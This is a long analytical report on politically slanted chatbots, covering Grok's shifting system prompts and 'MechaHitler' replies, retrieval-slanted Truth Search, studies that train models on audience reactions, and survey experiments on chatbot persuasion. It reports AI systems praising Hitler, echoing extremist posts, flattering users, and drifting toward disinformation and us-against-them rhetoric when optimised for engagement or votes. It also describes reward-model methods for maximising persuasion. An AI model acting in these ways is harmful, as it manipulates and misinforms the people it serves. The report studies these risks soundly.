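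The garbled words suggest crude engineering more than a failure to make Arya conservative. A user who wanted a conservative answer would usually have got one, but might not have got the same one the next day. That would be a problem for a company trying to keep a party's message consistent.

### Grok and its changing instructions

xAI did not have to retrain Grok to change its politics. A model's estimate of the next word depends on all the text before it, including the system prompt. Editing the prompt therefore changes the answers straight away while leaving the model as it was, and a second edit can undo the first.

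Grok also answers in public. Users of X, Elon Musk's social network, can tag it in a post and get a short reply. By the spring of 2025, many were asking it to settle their arguments, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Musk had promoted it as less beholden to liberal opinion than its rivals. In February 2025, users found that someone had manipulated Grok to avoid naming Musk when asked who spread misinformation, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

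In May 2025 Grok began bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users who had not asked about it. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, an employee had added a warning about it to the system prompt without approval, and xAI soon removed the warning. The edit was easy to notice because it affected replies on unrelated subjects. It might have lasted much longer if Grok had repeated the claim only when someone asked about South Africa.

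The July changes were company policy. In June, a user had complained about a Grok reply that described right-wing political violence as deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI rewrote Grok's instructions. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the new instructions were to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims as long as Grok could substantiate them. One user then received a reply that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", which cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

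On July 8, Grok's replies praised Hitler and used the name "MechaHitler". xAI temporarily took Grok offline, apologized and withdrew the instruction about politically incorrect claims. The company blamed an update to the code around the model, which it said had revived old instructions for about 16 hours and made Grok prone to echo extremist posts it was answering. If that is right, Grok was partly repeating its users' hatred back to them, which is close to sycophancy. It also means an operator who wants a somewhat more conservative chatbot can end up with one that few conservatives would want.

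xAI kept making changes. On July 11 it told Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly, and on July 15 it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. Grok's answers could change completely within days. On July 8 it put the number of genders at "potentially infinite", and by July 11 it called that idea "subjective fluff" and gave the number as two.

The New York Times measured the effect with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. Reporters accessed Grok through xAI's developer API and restored its old system prompts one at a time, according to The Decoder. By July 11, xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had shifted to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination,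 according to the Times summary in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

At least 21 of the 41 answers moved right, and about 14 moved left. These counts don't include how far each answer moved, so they don't show how much more conservative Grok became overall. Some answers may also have moved by chance, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two tries. Still, an operator trying to move a chatbot right would not want a third of its answers to move left. Roose makes the general point in *The chat-bot culture wars are here* that AI systems don't reliably follow instructions about how to behave.

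The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which lacks these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. That is good evidence that most of the public version's slant came from the prompt.

The Brookings researchers, by contrast, think fine-tuning is the most likely cause of Grok's rightward shift. Their example is from July 2025, when Grok's answer to a question about the biggest threat to Western civilization was misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version gave low birth rates as the answer. An edited prompt explains an overnight change at least as well as new training does, and the Times's comparison also supports that explanation. But Brookings compared Grok with results from 2024, and xAI may well have changed the model's training between the two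 tests.

Grok's scores in the Brookings tests were also mixed. It had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since the earlier test, yet Pew's quiz placed it among "establishment liberals". As late as June 2026, models marketed as conservative, including Grok, still cited left-leaning arguments more often on average, according to Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*

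Grok's answers could also take on a slant from the material it looked up. When a user asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict, Grok looked through Musk's posts on the subject before replying, according to Space Daily. Asked about the New York mayoral election, it wrote that one candidate's plans "could conflict with Elon's vision". In tests by the news agency AFP, Grok referred to Musk only for certain questions.

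### Truth Search and the choice of sources

With retrieval, the model writes its answer using passages found by a search as well as what it learned in training. An operator can slant the answers by limiting which sites the search may use, without giving the model partisan examples or instructions about which views to express. Each answer can list real articles as sources, which makes it look well researched.

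Truth Search is part of Truth Social, the social network owned by Donald Trump's media company. It runs on Perplexity, an AI search engine that normally draws on a wide range of websites. The Brookings researchers found that whatever they asked, Truth Search cited only a handful of conservative outlets.

Even with these sources, Truth Search scored left of centre on both scales of the Political Compass and landed in the "outsider left" on Pew's quiz. The researchers saw little sign that anyone had fine-tuned the model behind it. They also noticed that many of its sources had little to do with the question. When they asked whether public money should support independent broadcasters, it cited one article about public broadcasting and others about education, Trump at the United Nations, the House committee on the January 6 attack and the Chinese Communist Party.

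An article about the Chinese Communist Party doesn't help answer a question about broadcasting, so the model fell back on its training, which leaned left. A better selection of conservative articles might have had more effect. The quiz may also have been an unusually hard test for this method, because it asks about general values. A question about what happened in Congress yesterday requires facts that the model can't have learned in training, so the answer depends much more on which articles it finds. If those outlets all ignored a scandal, Truth Search might leave it out too. A fairer test would ask about recent news and check the answers for missing facts as well as opinions.

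Retrieval also lets outsiders get partisan material into a chatbot's answers without access to the chatbot itself. *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats* (Smith, 2026), a post on a conservative blog, describes an NPR investigation which found that ChatGPT cited fake local news sites promoting Democrats before the 2026 midterms. Nobody knows who runs the sites. OpenAI did not choose this slant, so ChatGPT does not count as a partisan chatbot on this evidence. But whoever built the sites influenced a chatbot that probably has far more users than Truth Search.

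A chatbot's documents can also lead it to give answers that go against its operator's political interests. On September 29, 2026, the Trump administration launched a chatbot at America.gov to help people find federal information and services. When asked about fraud in the 2020 election, it replied that official assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome. The next day it answered the same question by saying it did not comment on past elections, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It was unclear whether the administration had changed the chatbot's settings.

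The chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that the United States had the "worst inflation" ever under Joe Biden, citing official price data. So even if someone did step in, they made the chatbot avoid one subject without making it repeat the president's views on the rest. Refusing to answer can also favor one side by leaving out a fact that hurts it. Making a chatbot avoid a subject is probably easier than making it contradict the government's own records.

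### Who uses these products

There is little public data on how much people use partisan chatbots. The most detailed data covers Gab's account on X, which on July 12, 2025 began answering users who tagged it. Within a few weeks, users had tagged it in more than 92,000 posts and it had replied to about 62% of them, according to Blue Square Alliance Against Hate. The group also counted over 44 million posts tagging Grok since March of that year. That is nearly 500 times as many, and Grok's head start of a few months can't explain most of the difference.

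Neither figure shows how many people regularly use the chatbots. One person can tag an account hundreds of times, and some of those who tagged Gab's were probably mocking it. The figures also leave out people who use Arya on Gab's own site. Still, they suggest that a political slant reaches many more people when an operator adds it to a popular general chatbot than when it comes as a separate product.

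Arya was still running in June 2026, when Vivek (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, listed it among the chatbots in a new test of political slant. Myers and Thompson (2025), in *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America’s Political and Cultural Wars*, report on a competitor, Enoch, which is also aimed at a right-wing audience.

The left still seems to have no well-known equivalent in 2026. LeftWingGPT and the liberal chatbots from Brown and the Times were all demonstrations. Part of the reason may be lower demand, because mainstream chatbots already lean left on most tests and a left-wing company would have less new to offer. The technique works just as well for making a chatbot lean left, and a small left-wing product could exist without news coverage.

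### Cheap slant, stable slant and anger

Writing a system prompt is by far the cheapest method because the operator only has to edit text. Fine-tuning takes more skill and some money, but a local party branch could afford it at the prices Rozado paid. Retrieval costs more to run because each answer requires a search, although Truth Social avoided building a search engine by using Perplexity's.

Graham and colleagues offer the best comparison of how well a slant holds. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, and also put five of the training examples in the original model's system prompt. The prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning had on questions about economics, but much less on other subjects, especially with the right-leaning examples. The comparison slightly favors fine-tuning, which used 200 examples. But when they instead used the prompt to describe a free-market economist, the model's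 tone changed a lot and its views changed less coherently.

Fine-tuning therefore seems the best way to give a chatbot a consistent slant across many subjects. The slant also lasts until someone retrains or replaces the model, whereas xAI changed Grok's instructions several times in two months. But a fine-tuned model can still be erratic, as Arya was, and its operator can't fix a bad result by deleting a sentence from its instructions. Truth Search had the least success, though one poorly matched set of sources is weak evidence against retrieval. An operator can use all three methods together, and Arya may already combine two.

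These tests all measured slant, but some of the answers also attacked the other side. Grok's reply about Democrats called their policies divisive, and after the July change it also linked more violent incidents to the left than to the right. According to a summary of Myers and Thompson's article, Enoch and Arya have labelled protests as political violence while playing down what violent right-wing groups did. Gab's account on X invited users to share their most controversial opinions and favourite conspiracy theories, apparently to get more of them to respond.

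Fine-tuning can also make a model more extreme without anyone asking for that. On prompts that probed for hard-right views, Graham and colleagues' AI judge scored the original GPT-4.1 at 0.09 out of 1 for extremity and the version fine-tuned toward right-leaning economics at 0.28. On prompts that probed for hard-left views, the score also rose, from 0.11 to 0.31, so the training may have weakened the model's general caution as well as moving it to the right. When asked for the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning version argued that real redistribution of power usually requires violence or a credible threat of it.

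Text like this might make readers angry at their opponents, or it might put them off the chatbot. None of these researchers or journalists measured how users felt, so these cases don't show which is more common. A fairly easy first step would be to score Grok's replies from before and after the July change for the forms of outrage that Sobieraj and Berry counted on talk radio and cable. That would show whether the new prompt made the replies more insulting as well as more conservative. Finding out whether it made anyone angrier would require an experiment on people.

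Rozado could collect right-leaning answers in advance because he knew what they looked like. An operator who wanted to inflame users could collect insults the same way, but wouldn't know which ones would keep users furious and which would bore them, because that depends on the users. The operator would have to watch how people respond and train the model on their reactions.

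## What models write when they are trained to win an audience

A chatbot trained on its users' reactions might learn to provoke outrage even if its operator never asked for that. Whether it does depends on what people respond to and on how rewarding a model for those responses changes what it writes.

### What people share and what they reply to

The evidence on what people respond to comes mostly from social media. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, studied 563,312 messages about three divisive issues and counted words that express both an emotion and a moral judgment, such as "shame". Each additional such word was associated with 20% more sharing. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, found smaller increases of 15% when they repeated the study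 on 849,266 messages and 12% when they pooled 27 studies from five laboratories. At 12% per word, a post with three such words would get about 40% more shares than a similar post with none.

Mentioning the other party seems to matter more. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each extra word referring to the opposing side or its politicians was associated with 67% higher odds of a share. On Facebook, it was also associated with 3.3 times as many "angry" reactions for liberal outlets and 1.8 times as many for conservative ones. Laughing reactions were also much more common, so some of the engagement may be mockery.

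The researchers counted names and labels, though, not insults. One of the most shared posts from a liberal outlet simply announced that Donald Trump had been impeached, and that news would have spread in almost any wording. Hostility doesn't always work best, either. Solidarity with one's own side predicted engagement better after the attempt on Trump's life and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race in July 2024 than it had before, according to *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*.

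Park, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, studied about 400,000 videos from South Korean and American news channels. Videos with morally condemning titles and thumbnails got more views, likes and comments, and the link was strongest for comments. An operator who trains a model to attract comments may therefore get more outrage than one who trains it to attract views.

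X seems to have had this problem. Its "For You" feed ranks posts partly by how likely a user is to like, repost or reply to them. Suppose a given user has a 10% chance of liking a recipe and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, but a 2% chance of liking an insult to their party and a 3% chance of replying. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, the recipe scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.15 and the insult scores 0.02 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.32. The insult goes to the top of the feed, even though the user is only a fifth as likely to like it. (These numbers are invented.)

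In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024. Most interactions were likes and reposts, but users tended to reply to posts that clashed with their stated values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet they appeared to have an outsized influence on what the feed showed next. The pattern was stronger for Democrats, and the researchers don't know why. They measured clashing values, not anger, and observed the feed without changing it.

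Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in a post on August 18, 2026 that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest source of ragebait, meaning posts written to make people angry for attention. He said the company had known that angry replies were causing people to see more of it. X kept predicting replies, but Bier said that in July it gave predicted replies 15 times as much weight when the post came from a friend, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X did not comment, so Bier is the only source for the size of the drop. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) adds that its writer's own feed suggested otherwise.

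Engagement is also a poor guide to what people want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other side, which users said made them feel worse.

A language model can write new posts, while a feed can only select from existing ones. A developer can also train the model on which of its posts win over an audience.

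### Training on the winner

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how training a model to win an audience changes what it writes. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay about competition that pushes everyone to give up things they value. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

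In the election task, the model reads a candidate's biography and writes two statements, reasoning privately before each one. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays twenty voters, each with a particular life story. Each voter reads both statements, writes down some thoughts, and picks a statement. El and Zou then fine-tune the model on the statement with more votes and the reasoning that led to it. They discard the other statement, which is why the method is called rejection fine-tuning.

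The training program works by reducing a number called the loss. For rejection fine-tuning, it is:

RFT loss = −E[log π(w | a)]

Here *a* is the biography, *w* is the winning statement with its reasoning, and π(w | a) is the probability that the model would write *w* after reading *a*. E is the average over all training examples. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the winning statement. If training raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the loss on that example drops from about 2.3 to 1.6. Real statements have far smaller probabilities, but the loss is calculated the same way.

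A vote shows which statement won but not why. El and Zou's other method, text feedback, therefore also trains the model to predict what the voters wrote:

TFB loss = RFT loss − λ E[Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)]

The two statements are m₁ and m₂, tᵢ is what voter *i* wrote about them, and Σ sums over all 20 voters. λ is the weight on these predictions, which El and Zou set to 1. If several voters write that they like a candidate who names an enemy, the model gets that reason in words. With rejection fine-tuning, it would have to learn the pattern from the winning statements alone.

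Neither formula has a term for truth, anger or political opponents, and El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. Any increase in false or hostile statements would have to come from the selection of winners or from a side effect of training.

### What the trained models wrote

El and Zou then had simulated audiences choose between texts from the trained and untrained versions of each model. If training had made no difference, each version would have won half the time, so the gains in votes and engagement below are percentage points above 50. GPT-4o judged how many of the texts contained populist rhetoric or disinformation, and those percentages are averages of three rounds of judging.

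| Model and training | Votes gained | Populist campaign statements | Campaign statements with disinformation | Engagement gained | Social media posts with disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 26.69% | 5.70% | – | 1.66% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +2.41 | 30.01% | 6.97% | +5.44 | 3.97% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +3.04 | 29.87% | 7.23% | +7.51 | 4.79% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 23.02% | 5.08% | – | 7.78% |
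| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +4.16 | 24.45% | 6.41% | +2.82 | 6.64% |
| Llama, text feedback | +4.87 | 24.97% | 6.41% | +2.43 | 5.53% |

Of these measures, populist rhetoric comes closest to inflaming an audience, because it sets ordinary people against an enemy. For one candidate, the untrained model wrote of a "powerful defender of our Constitution" without saying who was attacking it. Both trained versions blamed the "radical progressive left", though nobody had asked them to name an enemy.

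Overall, the share of populist statements rose modestly, by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points, and more than a fifth were already populist before training. Llama gained more votes than Qwen while adding less populism, so something other than populism must have helped its statements win. A model can apparently become more popular without becoming much more hostile.

The most striking figure in the paper is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. With text feedback, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from roughly 17 to 49 posts in a test set of 1,024. The judge still found no disinformation in about 95% of the posts.

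Some of these were small errors. One source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. A wrong death toll is a fault in a news post, but it wouldn't necessarily make anyone angrier at the other party.

On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell instead, from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback, even though its posts became more engaging. Llama started out much worse than Qwen and was still slightly worse after training. Training to win an audience therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful.

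El and Zou's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining results from two models. The 4.9% gain in vote share came from Llama trained with text feedback. The 22.3% increase in disinformation and 12.5% increase in populist rhetoric came from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points in vote share.

### An audience made of language models

To see how much the results depended on the audience, El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of a life story. Populist rhetoric again rose for both models and both methods, by 14% to 25% of its starting level. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average. In social media posts, it rose for Qwen with text feedback but fell in the other three combinations of model and method. The increase in populism therefore looks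 more robust than the increase in disinformation, although the bigger headline figure was for disinformation.

Both audiences still ran on GPT-4o-mini, so new biographies can't remove any bias in the model itself. There is some reason to suspect that it favors polarized content. The audit *Polarization by Default* (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google select social media content. Models from all three companies favored more polarized posts, especially when the prompt gave no guidance about what to look for. An audience made of such models may reward divisive writing more than real voters would.

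El and Zou checked one result with people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. That is 6.2 points above an even split, close to the 5.9-point gain the simulation had predicted. A split this uneven would rarely occur by chance.

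That is encouraging for simulated shoppers, but El and Zou ran no such check on campaign statements or social media posts. The result could easily be different in politics, because voters may love or hate a statement for the party it attacks, and few shoppers feel that strongly about rival brands of phone case. The participants also couldn't check whether a product matched its description. In one of El and Zou's examples, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the original description never mentioned. A buyer would notice such a mistake when the case arrived, but a voter might never discover a similar one in a campaign statement.

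A safeguard might block attempts to repeat the election task with a leading company's model. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's system rejected the job because of its election content. Graham and colleagues' slanted economics answers had been accepted, perhaps because they never mentioned a party or a candidate.

### Making the news more engaging

*Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) uses 13,508 *New York Times* articles from January 2019 to May 2021 to study what happens when news publishers ask a model for livelier writing. GPT-4o-mini scored each article for how engaging and how polarizing it was, and the researchers checked its scores against human ratings of about 1,000 articles. The more engaging articles tended to be more polarizing, even among articles on similar topics.

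The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini, without training it for the task, to rewrite the articles to be more engaging. The new versions scored higher on engagement and were, on average, more polarizing. When the researchers asked for less engaging versions, polarization went down. The articles whose engagement changed most also tended to change most in polarization.

Cheng and colleagues use "polarization" to mean how far an article leans to one side. A more polarized version of a moderately left-leaning article, for example, might be extremely left-leaning. In this report's terms, that is closer to slant than to inflaming. They measured engagement by asking a model or a person to judge the text, not by counting clicks or subscriptions.

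The researchers then trained their own models, starting with the open model Llama-3-8B. One method, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of texts so that it becomes more likely to write the preferred text than the other. When the researchers marked the more engaging text in each pair as preferred, the model's articles became more engaging and more polarizing.

They addressed this by training for both aims at once. They first fine-tuned Llama on pairs of original articles and more engaging rewrites. Next, they used comparisons between texts to build a separate model that scores polarization. Finally, they trained the writing model on the engagement preferences again, this time adjusting for the polarization score. Two weights set how much each aim counts.

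Suppose rewrite A scores 8 for engagement and 6 for polarization, and rewrite B scores 7 and 3. If only engagement counts, A wins. If engagement has a weight of 0.7 and polarization is subtracted with a weight of 0.3, A scores 5.6 − 1.8 = 3.8 and B scores 4.9 − 0.9 = 4.0, so B wins even though it is slightly less engaging.

Cheng and colleagues trained on 80% of their data and kept 10% for the final test, in which Gemini, Claude 3 and human raters compared the results. The model trained both to engage readers and to limit polarization made articles more engaging without significantly increasing polarization. Of the 12 writing features the researchers examined, it mainly adjusted those that affect polarization strongly and engagement less, such as provocative language and balance between viewpoints. Giving more weight to limiting polarization made the articles more neutral but usually less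 engaging.

So the side effect is avoidable if someone measures it and accepts slightly less engagement. But a partisan operator could easily use the same control to increase slant. In an extension, Cheng and colleagues trained a version that favoured left-leaning perspectives.

### Learning from real people's reactions

Models could also be trained on real people's reactions instead of a simulated audience's judgments. For *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) collected about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities and trained a small model to predict which ones other users would upvote. They counted a comment as a success if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. The predictor was right about 71% of the time. They then used its predictions as the reward for training six other models, in one version on ordinary chatbot conversations and in another on Reddit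 conversations.

After training on the ordinary conversations, all six models did worse on a test of resisting popular misconceptions, and five of the six wrote less toxic text. After training on Reddit conversations, three did worse on the misconceptions test and three did better, and toxicity also rose in three and fell in three. In Scott and Roberts's experiment, rewarding models with human approval didn't always make them more toxic, and it seems to have reduced truthfulness more consistently than it increased toxicity. They didn't test for political bias.

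One likely explanation is that Reddit votes express approval, and the posts people approve of differ from those they argue with or share. In *The Politics Attention Makes*, Törnberg (2026) found such a difference between likes and shares on X. He trained models to predict a post's likes and shares from its text, adjusting for the author's follower count and the time of posting. Posts with personal stories, warmth and respect tended to get more likes. Posts without links tended to be shared more if they contained insults or attacks on people's identity, and less if they were respectful or nuanced. On Mastodon, a smaller network that doesn't centrally rank posts by engagement, shares were associated mainly with reasoning and compassion, and only slightly with insults.

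Even on X, Törnberg found that predicted engagement, measured by likes and shares combined, peaked at a fairly low level of toxicity and then declined. The top 1% of posts were typically less toxic than the average post. So a model trained on these reactions would be more likely to produce steady needling than anything like Grok's praise of Hitler.

Törnberg also had GPT-5-mini rewrite nine neutral statements in eight styles, including angry, populist and purely informational, and used the models for each network to pick the version with the most predicted engagement. The gains were small when the rewrites had to stay close to the original meaning, but about four to six times as large when they could stray further. The winning versions then had more moral emotion and more talk of "us". One rewrite added "it's infuriating" to a plain sentence about parliament reviewing a housing plan. Here,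 GPT-5-mini had been told to write angry versions, but the choice among the styles was based on patterns in what real people had liked and shared. Törnberg did not show the winning versions to readers.

### From simulated voters to paying users

The simulations show that an operator can get more us-against-them rhetoric without asking for it. They also cost little to run and expose nobody to the output, so a developer could use them to compare several kinds of reward before releasing anything. They are much less useful for predicting how far a commercial chatbot would drift toward such rhetoric.

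El and Zou's simulated voters read two statements and chose one. They couldn't look anything up, argue, get bored or close the window, as real users can. El and Zou acknowledge that people with outside knowledge might punish invented claims, in which case the simulated increase in disinformation would be too high. On the other hand, each model went through its training examples only once. A company could keep collecting reactions and retraining for years, and small shifts might add up.

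Which reaction a model is trained to win probably matters as much as how realistic its audience is. Every message a user types to a chatbot is a kind of reply. A company that rewarded its model for longer conversations could get the same result as X, because people in an argument keep typing. Rewarding good ratings might instead produce a chatbot that flatters its users, and rewarding renewed subscriptions might produce one that is useful. People disagree about which of these goals AI companies have the strongest commercial reason to pursue.

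Outrage may not be needed to keep people happy. Around the 2024 election, researchers gave 2,000 Republicans and Democrats on the social network Bluesky one of three custom feeds for two months. Northwestern University's *Detox for Social Media* reports that redesigned ranking reduced divisive posts and made the network more enjoyable. However, a feed can always show other posts instead, while a chatbot has to give some answer when a user asks about the other party.

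A simulation of this kind doesn't measure hostility, however well it predicts people's choices. GPT-4o-mini can pick the more combative statement without feeling anything, and a real voter might pick it and be no angrier afterwards. To measure the effect on hostility, researchers could randomly assign people to read campaign statements that Llama wrote before or after its training, then ask them to rate both parties on a feeling thermometer. This would take little more work than the test with shoppers that El and Zou have already run.

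## Survey experiments on how far a chatbot can move opinions

Simulated voters can choose between two statements, but they have no opinions to change, so researchers study a chatbot's effect on opinions with real people. They usually pay people to take part online, ask how much they agree with a political statement, and randomly assign them to different conversations. Some spend a few minutes typing to a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, while a control group chats about something unrelated or talks to a neutral chatbot. Everyone then answers the same question again.

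Researchers need the control group because people's answers can drift between the two surveys regardless of the chatbot. Suppose agreement with a rent freeze rises from 50 to 61 on a 100-point scale among people who talked to the persuasive chatbot, and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The chatbot's effect is then 9 points, the 11-point rise minus the control group's 2-point rise. Researchers often call these percentage points, but a 9-point effect doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved 9 points, or a few people might have moved a long way while the rest didn't move.

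### Chatbots with a liberal or conservative slant

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment that most closely resembles using a partisan chatbot. The researchers used hidden instructions to make GPT-3.5 liberal, conservative or neutral, then let 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats ask it whatever they wanted, without telling them it might be slanted.

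In the first task, participants learned about two obscure topics. One was a topic conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to leave than ordinary marriage. The other was a topic liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. Most people used the chatbot like a search engine, and about 81% of first messages asked what the topic was. The table shows changes in support relative to people who talked to the neutral version.

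| Topic | Participants | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative-backed | Democrats | Less support | More support |
| Conservative-backed | Republicans | Less support | No clear difference |
| Liberal-backed | Democrats | No clear difference | Less support |
| Liberal-backed | Republicans | No clear difference | Less support |

Republicans probably had little room to become more favourable to conservative topics. On the liberal topics, the supposedly neutral chatbot had already moved both parties to the left, so the liberal version had no further effect. Where slant had an effect, it also moved people from the opposing party. On conservative topics, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger rightward shift compared with those who used the neutral version.

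In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They showed the chatbot their plan, discussed it and then revised it. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Almost half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion, compared with about 6% in the first task.

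The slanted versions argued for their budgets in much the same way as the neutral one, but with different themes. The conservative chatbot wrote more about security, for example, and the liberal one more about fairness. A user watching for loaded language or crude tricks could easily have missed the difference.

After using a slanted version of the chatbot, 54% of people correctly judged that it was biased. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing the bias protected them from its influence. But only about 100 people noticed, and they were not a randomly assigned group, so the study could have missed a modest protective effect.

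### Campaigning for real candidates

The Lacey Act might be an unusually easy subject for a persuasive chatbot because few people have firm views on it. Hause Lin and colleagues tested a much harder subject, the 2024 US presidential election, in a study that *Nature* published in December 2025. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that they recruited 2,306 US citizens before the election and randomly matched each with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them.

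Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that a three-round conversation with a chatbot moved people about 2 to 3 points towards its candidate on a 100-point scale. The effect was larger on people who had initially opposed that candidate. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. But David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a shift of a couple of points was "not a huge effect".

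The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with chatbots that supported the main candidates on each side. The effects were larger there, around 10 points among opposition voters, according to Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) also describes shifts of 10 points or more in many cases. A conversation about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs also had a double-digit effect.

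Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years by then, so a six-minute conversation could tell them little new. Most people in Massachusetts had presumably thought much less about psychedelics. The same reasoning would explain why slanted chatbots were so persuasive on Fisher's obscure topics. It explains the results in Canada and Poland less well, since voters there also knew the main parties.

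Vargiu and Nai report that conversations about policy moved people more than conversations about personality. Lin's team also looked for 27 persuasive tactics in the transcripts. Supplying facts was among the best predictors of success, while emotional appeals were less common and less effective. These findings about tactics are correlations, because the chatbots chose their own tactics.

People who already supported the chatbot's candidate became only slightly more favourable. This seriously limits how far a stand-alone partisan chatbot can move opinions, because its users probably agree with it already.

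### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

A much larger British study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested which design choices matter. In the study, 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. Participants could leave after two exchanges, but the average persuasive conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

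In the British study, a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them about 9. The advantage of conversation was slightly larger for GPT-4.5. An earlier American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found neither interactive nor tailored messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British study was far bigger and could detect smaller differences, but the two studies also used different models and kinds of conversation.

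The researchers tried several ways to make the chatbots more persuasive. The table shows each gain in points and relative to the effect without the change.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that stresses facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Reward model, leading companies' models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
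| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 7.3 | 0.3 (could be chance) | 4% |
| Personalization | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Ten times the computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |

The study's headline figures are gains of "as much as" 51% from post-training and 27% from prompting. Post-training is any training after a model has learned from its main body of text. The 27% is relative to a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. That prompt moved people 8.34 points, so the gain is about 2.3 points. A 51% gain on an effect of 7.3 points would be 3.7 points, but that is the most post-training achieved. The average gain from the reward model was smaller, as the table shows.

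A reward model is a second model that scores what the chatbot might write. Hackenburg and colleagues built theirs by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how much each person's opinion had changed. They trained it to predict, from the conversation so far and a possible next reply, how much the person's opinion would change. Each time a participant sent a message, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

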